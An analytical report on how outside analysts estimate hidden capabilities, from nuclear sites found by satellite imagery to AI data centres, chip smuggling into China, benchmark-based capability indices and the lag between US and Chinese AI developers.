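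Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, located a suspected reactor about seven weeks after Israel bombed it. Officials had already told journalists that it resembled a North Korean reactor. Albright and Brannan searched a commercial satellite image of the region and found a building with sides about 47 metres long, roughly the same as the reactor building at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. A pump station on the Euphrates could have supplied cooling water. An older image on Google Earth showed the building without the pump station, and they admitted that its purpose would have been very difficult to interpret from that image.

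Syria had also disguised the reactor. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) points out that the North Korean reactor has a tall stack and a separate cooling tower, neither of which was visible in Syria.

Governments discovered the reactor earlier, but they too needed more than satellite images. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) recounts that American eavesdroppers noticed many telephone calls between North Korea and Al Kibar in 2004. According to Ogle Earth's *Syria reactor ISIS report points to late discovery* (2008), American analysts found the building in 2005 but could not tell what it was for. They called it an "enigma facility" until the spring of 2007, when they obtained photographs of the inside, reportedly from Israel. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, later said that they would soon have worked it out anyway, because Syria laid cooling pipes to the river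 that spring. Lewis, who quotes this account in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), is suspicious of how well it reflects on the agency. Even if Hayden was right, decisive evidence visible from outside appeared only months before the bombing.

### Guessing what is under a roof

In July 2018, researchers in California located a suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, North Korea, after a newspaper reported its existence. The plant's main building had looked complete from the outside since 2003.

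38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) concluded that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts. The building seemed to lack the air conditioning that centrifuges need, and it appeared to have a heavy upper floor, which would be odd above delicate machines. An enrichment plant of that size would also need 40 to 60 transfers of uranium gas cylinders a year, and governments watching the site had not reported any. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (March 2024) judged from the interior walls of a new annex that the annex would contain storage rooms, workshops or offices.

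That September, North Korea published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, inspecting a hall full of centrifuges. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) matched them to Kangson. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now calls Kangson an enrichment plant, and AsiaOne's *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that the annex has started operating. 38 North was probably wrong about the main building, though some doubt remains because the IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009. Its argument was careful but relied heavily on analysts not having seen certain things, which may have been hidden or hard to spot.

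Analysts did much better once North Korea had shown them the inside of its plants. Lewis and Lair (2025), in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon*, used the photographs to estimate how tightly North Korea packs its centrifuges. They then measured a new building at Yongbyon, whose 95-metre main hall was about as long as older enrichment halls there and in Pakistan. They calculated that the building could hold 24 to 32 *cascades*, or linked groups of centrifuges, and produce 73 to 98 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. In September 2026 the IAEA put the building's capacity at up to 28 cascades. According to Zwirko (2026), in *UN watchdog voices 'serious concern' over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, the agency confirmed two months later that North Korea had expanded an older plant at Yongbyon, which a specialist news service had reported in September. Analysts knew where to look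 because they had been watching Yongbyon for decades.

### Who tells analysts where to look

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz. The group had the right location but wrongly said the site was for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, published commercial satellite images of Natanz and said it was probably a centrifuge plant.

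The US government already knew about Natanz when the NCRI, an Iranian group, revealed it. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006) cites reports that American analysts had suspected the site for about a year by then, and had given the IAEA its coordinates around June. Lewis, who wrote the article, believes that someone leaked the information to the NCRI, which would mean the public discovery came from government intelligence.

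Open-source analysts needed a similar hint in two of the other cases:

| Site | US intelligence suspected it | Analysts publicly identified it | What led them there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About late 2001 | December 2002 | An opposition group's announcement |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2005 | October 2007 | The bombing and official leaks |
| Kangson, North Korea | By 2008 | July 2018 | A press report based partly on a defector |
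| Yumen, China | Not publicly known | June 2021 | Domes at a training area |

People who offer such tips often have their own aims. In 2015 the same Iranian group tried to stop a nuclear agreement with Iran by claiming that the company Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) describes how Lewis's team disproved this within a week. Maritan made secure documents such as identity cards, and satellite images showed no construction at the office during the relevant period.

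Official confirmation can mislead too. After analysts located Kangson, an American official told a journalist that it was the site US intelligence had been watching. This confirmed that the analysts had found the right building, but it was not independent evidence that the building contained centrifuges. Similarly, if a government or rival company says that an AI developer has a hidden data centre, finding the building would not confirm what is inside it.

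Analysts also choose many of their targets from the news. *Geo4Nonpro 2.0* (Hanham, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) describes a website where invited experts marked features on satellite images of suspected weapons sites. Its first seven projects covered two sites each in North Korea and Russia, and one each in Iran, China and Myanmar. Kangson, in North Korea, attracted the most visitors. A project on Syrian chemical weapons sites launched nearly two months after news coverage peaked and attracted little attention. Most of its marks came from one person who claimed to be in high school.

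Searching hardest where a secret site is most likely makes sense, but it distorts comparisons between countries. Suppose one ordinary factory in 50 looks like an enrichment plant from above. Analysts who examine 500 factories in one country and 50 in another will find ten false suspects in the first and one in the second, even if neither country is hiding anything. Analysts who search China for secret AI data centres much more thoroughly than other countries would likewise find more false suspects there.

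### How often they are right

Nobody appears to have systematically scored open-source nuclear estimates, as Miller did for American intelligence. The organisers of Geo4Nonpro said in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that they would report how well participants did, and that an internal team would analyse the same sites. Their 2018 report describes what participants marked but gives no accuracy score.

The best available check on outside estimates is the US government's 2010 disclosure that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads in September 2009. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, reported that FAS's February 2009 estimate was off by 87. Korda says that a newer estimate FAS was about to publish was off by 13. Both errors are under 2 percent, but the United States is an unusually easy case because it releases budgets, treaty data and old government files. Schneider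 (2023) accuses FAS of consistently undercounting Russian warheads, and Russia has published no total to check this against.

Open-source analysts are best known for their successes, but a list of discoveries leaves out the sites that nobody has found. People who estimate AI developers' hardware could check their accuracy as the Federation of American Scientists did, by publishing their figures before companies disclose their own.

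## What chips, buildings and power use show about AI developers

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes estimates of this kind for AI data centres. It started with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It now covers 96 sites, and on 3 December 2026 it estimated that they held 46 percent of the world's working AI hardware, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

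Analysts can't see the chips inside a data centre, but they can count the cooling equipment, which is usually on the roof or beside the building. This equipment is bulky because the largest AI data centres draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and their chips turn nearly all of it into heat.

### From cooling units to chips

Like the nuclear analysts, Epoch AI's analysts mostly need someone to tell them where to look. They learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other organisations' databases and Epoch AI's own earlier research. After The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, they searched images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth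 with Satellite Imagery* also concludes that images are better for following a known site than for finding a new one.

Warehouses and factories can look much like data centres from above. What gives a data centre away is the combination of cooling units with fans, long rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Once the analysts are confident about the building, they count the cooling units and measure the fans. Specifications for hundreds of cooling products tell them roughly how much heat a unit of that type and size can remove. They then calculate the *IT power*, which is the power available to the computing equipment:

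IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. To get the whole site's power, they multiply IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others.

Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. It estimates that a site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks and the rest on land, buildings and utilities.

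The cooling estimate is the weakest step when there is no other evidence to check it against. Depending on how the owner runs the equipment, the true cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it. Errors have been smaller in practice. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what a permit implied. Where they had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of it. They had adjusted the model to fit some of these cases, so the comparison overstates its accuracy, but they expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

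Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because the figure was far too high for a building of that size, but they might have missed a smaller one. Permits, utility records and company statements help to catch such errors. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147.

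Images can also show where companies' statements or permits don't match what they have built. Khazna, a data centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new site in Ajman were complete. According to the Federation of American Scientists study, the foundations were still unfinished on 3 April, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had permission for 15.

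### A worked example

Suppose outsiders estimate from the equipment at a site that it can use 130 MW in total. Total power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, which leaves about 100 MW for computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) allows about 1 kilowatt for each H100, so the site could run about 100,000 of them and would cost around $3.8 billion.

If a developer uses every chip to train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and the chips average 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, the run takes

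10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Errors in the cooling estimate carry straight through to this figure, and so do errors in the assumed utilisation:

| Assumption | Size of the training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Cooling estimate wrong by a factor of 1.4 | 2.5–4.8 × 10^26 |
| Cooling estimate wrong by a factor of 2 | 1.7–6.9 × 10^26 |
| Factor of 2, and utilisation between 30 and 50 percent | 1.3–8.6 × 10^26 |

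All of these are above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could therefore be fairly sure that the site is big enough to train a model the law covers, but would have little idea how big a model it could train.

The estimate also depends on the power assumed for each chip and the number format used in training. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and with the overheads that Epoch AI uses for newer servers, 100 MW would support only about 82,000 of them. But Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, and an H100's peak speed is about twice as high in that format as in the 16-bit format used for the 10^15 figure. At the same utilisation, a developer would get nearly 7 × 10^26 FLOP from the same building.

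The type of chip can matter more than any of this. These are the four sites with the most IT power for which Epoch AI lists both figures, followed by a large Chinese site that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
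| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 476 |

New Carlisle uses the most power but has about a quarter less computing capacity than Colossus 2. Horinger runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips and has well under half of Abilene's computing capacity per megawatt. An analyst who assumed Horinger used American chips would estimate its capacity at about 200,000 H100-equivalents. That error would be larger than the likely error in the cooling estimate, and photographs of the roof would not reveal it.

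### Following the chips instead

Analysts can also trace chips from the factories that make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and most of its customers' sales leave traces in financial reports. Koopmanschap and Barten use accounts from Epoch AI, which traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers.

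Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is loose, since a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2. The missing chips are probably scattered among many owners, though the accounts alone can't establish that.

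China is the largest gap in this evidence. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied some anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. On the export side, the analysts counted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted. Two cases account for nearly 90% of these. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Most of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never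 have reached China. After adjusting for this and for undetected smuggling, the analysts estimated a total of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors by each one's likely sales and got about 700,000.

The two results are close, but that is only mildly reassuring. The analysts assumed investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but they allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. For the vendor calculation, they assumed a typical vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. They borrowed much of the method for that calculation from an earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025), which put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000, so the two organisations' estimates are not independent.

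Customs records provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, although some of these servers may also appear in the court cases.

China's total stock of AI chips is proportionally less uncertain than the number smuggled, because Epoch AI's figures imply that China bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total between 1.5 and 2.8 million, with a central estimate a little under 2 million. On that estimate, the whole country would have had roughly as much AI hardware as OpenAI alone was using. The total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, a practice American rules generally allow.

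### How small a site analysts can find

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier to find data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW.

They explain why the cut-off might fall near there. A site of 10 MW carries a large cooling plant on a fairly small building, which is unusual. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, and a 10 MW data centre can fit into about 2,000 square metres. Smaller data centres use the same sort of cooling as ordinary businesses. The last column shows what each size could do in a 100-day run, on the assumptions in the worked example:

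| H100-equivalents | Power | What sets the site apart from above | 100-day training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little; hospitals and hotels have similar equipment | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing | 3.5 × 10^23 |

At the top of its range, a site that satellites might miss could exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, but it would need more than nine months to reach California's.

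Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one small study is weak evidence for a general limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The result also doesn't show how often a classifier raises false alarms. If analysts ran one over five million large buildings and it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, they would have 5,000 false alarms. By one estimate, there are only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. Many of those do ordinary computing, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Electricity records have the same problem, because cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, and a single one in the United States can draw as much as 500 MW.

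All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can't rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They describe this estimate as very uncertain. A site at the top of the range, the size used in the worked example, could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who finds no such site in a secretive country should say that one probably doesn't exist, but that they can't rule it out.

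### From chips to what a developer can do

To infer anything about a developer's models from even a perfect count of the chips in a building, an analyst has to assume that the developer uses the building, that it uses the chips to train models, and that it trains them about as efficiently as other developers do.

Knowing who owns AI chips often doesn't reveal who uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for any given site is often secret. SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, rents some of their capacity to Anthropic and Google, so an analyst who attributed all of it to SpaceX's own models would overestimate SpaceX's computing power and underestimate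 Anthropic's and Google's. Tracing a model back to its hardware often isn't possible either, because at least 40 percent of top models come with no information about the hardware used, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*.

Analysts can partly avoid the problem by estimating each developer's total instead of assigning buildings one by one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this from companies' statements about power, financial filings and other analysts' figures. For December 2025 it gives:

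| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody can be sure which had more. Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The main difficulty with Google and Meta is that outsiders know roughly how many chips each parent company owns, but not how it divides them between its AI laboratory and other uses, such as advertising, search or cloud customers.

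AI developers usually use most of their chips for work other than training models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving customers and research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing power went to experiments, and only a minority to the final training runs that produce a finished model.

How a developer divides its chips between tasks greatly affects estimates of its largest training run. If OpenAI had put all 1.74 million H100-equivalents into one run for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, it could have reached about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. If half of them had been serving customers and a quarter of the rest had been on the main run, the figure would have been about 7.5 × 10^26. The quarter is only an illustration, but any realistic split leaves the actual run far below what the fleet could do. The larger figure still matters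 because it shows how far the developer could go if it changed its priorities, without building more data centres. Thermal images may show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a model or serving chatbot users.

The assumption about efficiency is the hardest to check from outside. A developer with better data and methods can get the same ability from fewer operations, and DeepSeek's models drew attention to this in 2025. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP today would need about 3.9 × 10^25 in two years, which 11,000 H100s could manage in 100 days. That would require a site of about 11 MW instead of 100 MW, close to the smallest that Clymer's classifier reliably found. Hardware counts therefore become less useful over time for judging who can reach a given capability, although they still help show who can train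 the largest models of the day.

Differences in efficiency also make comparisons between countries risky. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. If both had equally good methods, the country with more chips could train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. But the seven-to-one ratio can't be converted into a lead of a particular number of months. A Chinese developer could concentrate its chips on one project, and much of the American total belongs to companies that compete with one another or sell computing power to others.

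### Ceilings and lead times

Hardware is most useful for ruling out claims. With 81,000 H100-equivalents, Huawei's site at Horinger would need almost a year at 40 percent utilisation to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. An analyst could therefore reject a claim that a developer had done it there in three months, without knowing anything about the model. The argument fails if the developer also had chips elsewhere, and it doesn't apply if the developer copied a finished model or gave an existing one a little extra training for a dangerous task.

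A developer's chips are evidence that it could build a model with dangerous capabilities. Even a million chips don't show that it has a model near such a capability, so a chip count doesn't set a minimum for how capable its models are.

By watching data center construction, a government can often tell well in advance that someone will be able to attempt a much larger training run. The sites that Epoch AI followed in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total power. This warning is useful because the computing capacity of the largest sites is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

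The dates are less reliable. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would probably pass 1 gigawatt of total power by July 2026. By its latest figures, New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene seem to have done so, while Microsoft's site near Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio have not. Epoch also expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site has 1.1 million. These misses are small compared with those in the nuclear record, but in each case the site fell short of the forecast. Predictions based on construction plans will therefore probably be too early about when a developer could start a larger run.

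## What released models and test scores show

A chip count shows only what a developer could train, whereas outsiders can test a released model to see what it can do. If testers get the model to turn a software flaw into a working attack, they have shown that its developer has reached that dangerous capability. A failed test doesn't rule the capability out, because a tester who tries harder might succeed with the same model, and the developer may have a stronger one that it hasn't released. Tests of released models therefore show only the minimum that a developer's models can do, which this report calls the *at-least rule*.

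A product's abilities don't always show what its developer can train. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Fugu Ultra, a product from the Japanese company Sakana AI that switches between other companies' models. Sakana says it can match Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first kept from general release because of its hacking skill. Even if Sakana is right, that doesn't show it could train such a model itself.

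Outsiders can apply the rule most fully to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can remove a model's refusals, train it further and run it for as long as they like. According to Epoch AI, nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight at the end of 2025, while the leading American ones were closed. Outsiders could therefore test the Chinese models more thoroughly, but some Chinese developers have since begun to keep models closed.

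### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark can't be used to track developers for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Developers may also publish results on different tests. Epoch AI avoids both problems by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

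score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Analysts can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so the scale needs fixed points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

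Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| 120 | 5% |
| 140 | 27% |
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 73% |
| 180 | 95% |
| 190 | 98% |

Ten points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score in the middle of the range, but only three near the top.

The method assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false but defend it as the simplest place to start. It works fairly well, since the fitted values explained on average 81 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A developer's models could likewise be much better at one dangerous skill than predicted from their general score.

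### Turning points into months

The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI finds. That was when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At this pace a gap of 7 points is worth

7 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6 months.

Models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the same gap would be worth 14 months.

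New models arrive in jumps, so analysts also have to decide which dates to compare. A blogger, scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three choices: the nearest leading model below the follower's score, the nearest one above it, or a smooth line through all the leaders. Epoch AI's scores from September 2026 give these lags for two famous Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI:

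| Lag measured from | R1 (20 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the last record-setting US model it beat | 4.3 months | 5.3 months |
| Release of the first US model that beat it | 1.1 months | 4.4 months |
| Date when the US trend line reached its score | 2.2 months | 5.1 months |

For R1, the choice of method changes the estimated lag by a factor of four. The scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 157.3 points, with a 90 percent range of 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months behind the trend. A reported drop in the lag from six months to five could therefore easily be noise.

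### Why a score can mislead

A test is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in a model's training data, which makes the model look more able than it is. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in leading models' results on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence. This is reassuring about AIME 2025 but doesn't show that other tests are uncontaminated. Training on very similar questions can also raise a score, even if the test's own questions weren't in the training data.

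A test is *saturated* when it has become so easy for the best models that their scores barely differ. In the example above, models with capabilities of 150 and 160 score 50 and 73 percent. If both gain 30 points of capability, they score 95 and 98 percent. The weaker model is still 10 points behind, or nearly nine months at the recent pace, but the difference in scores has fallen from 23 percentage points to three, so it seems to have almost caught up if you look only at the scores.

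Scores also depend on *test-time computation*, the computing power a model uses while working on an answer. Testers usually limit this by capping the number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is a study by a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The team gave OpenAI and Anthropic models up to 5 million tokens, rather than the usual 64,000, for each attempt at a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They also let models submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right.

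Models continued to improve in hacking, mathematics and several other areas when their budgets were raised well past the usual limits. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so a fixed low budget increasingly understated what they could do. Telling a model when it is right is realistic for hacking, since a hacker also finds out whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for biology, where checking an answer can take weeks in a laboratory.

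The experiment included no Chinese models. But if the most advanced models gain the most from extra computation, tests that use little of it will understate their lead over rival models. A government with many chips could also get much better results from a model than its published scores.

### How far behind Chinese developers are

All these problems affect the closely watched comparison between American and Chinese AI developers. Epoch AI measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding how long ago the United States had one as good. No Chinese model beat GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, a lag of 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own benchmarks. Two company officials gave their personal judgments in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence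 in National Security*, soon after Kimi K3 came out.

Other estimates are percentage differences in performance. Caixin Global (2026) reports one from Stanford's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports one from Bloomberg Intelligence. China Daily, a state newspaper, gives a third in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag or gap |
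|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best US and Chinese models | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| Caixin Global, from Stanford | April 2026 | Best US and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 points |
| *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* | June 2026 | US and Chinese models | 6%, down from 9% in May |
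| Freeman Spogli Institute, Anthropic's official | Summer 2026 | Frontier models | 6 to 9 months |
| Freeman Spogli Institute, OpenAI's official | Summer 2026 | Frontier models | About 6 months |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Best US and Chinese models | About 3% |

Epoch AI's scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro about nine months behind the US trend, close to CAISI's estimate of eight. But CAISI's estimate covers only that model, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored slightly higher.

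The percentages don't contradict these figures, because a percentage gap doesn't correspond to a fixed length of time. Stanford's 2.7% and CAISI's eight months both date from April 2026 and could both be right. Gaps in points don't convert reliably to months either. At 14 points a year, the 8-point gap between open and closed models would equal seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four. Epoch AI also notes that 8 points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI released those more than eight months apart. These estimates probably differ because scores rise in jumps rather than at a steady rate.

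Chinese developers have not steadily closed the gap with US developers, although headlines about record lows suggest they have. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, estimates from Epoch AI's chart that the gap was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It was about 5 when Kimi K3 came out. The gap is smallest just after a Chinese release, which is also when most people write about it. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index in July and ninth by mid-September.

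### Two surprises

At the end of 2024, DeepSeek's best model, V3, was more than 9 points behind OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 25 days later, and it was 3 points behind. In under a month, the best Chinese score had risen by as much as the American record rises in nearly half a year. R1 was a reasoning model, a type of model that OpenAI had shown to work four months earlier.

Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek, as were many leading American developers. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that they had missed public signs. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek's ambitions since 2023, private analysts such as SemiAnalysis had written about its abilities, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. The article acknowledges the benefit of hindsight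 and can't rule out a secret warning. It cites no earlier forecast with a date, so nobody can calculate how wrong the officials were. The last clear measurement, the 14-month lag of May 2024, would have led them to expect such a model much later.

In June 2026 Axios reported, after speaking to officials, that China and Japan had gained on the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected. That week the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI that could cripple governments and businesses was months rather than years away. Axios doesn't give the agencies' earlier forecast, so this error can't be measured either.

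Kimi K3 then surprised Silicon Valley in July, though its score was less surprising than R1's. Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 points, so the usual 8-point gap would have put the best Chinese model at 154.5. Kimi K3 scored almost 3 points higher than that, a difference of about ten weeks of progress. Some people had expected even more. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Mythos by the end of the year.

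Outsiders also have difficulty knowing which developers to watch. Between January and July 2026, the Chinese developer with the best score on Epoch AI's index changed five times, among Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. An analyst who followed DeepSeek because of its R1 model would have been following a company that did not hold the top Chinese score.

### Progress that depends on the leader

A developer can raise its model's scores by distillation, which means training the model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. American companies object when rivals use false accounts to distill their models.

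On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale since late 2024. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, summarises the main claims:

| Company | What the agencies say it did |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024 |
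| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and training data |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

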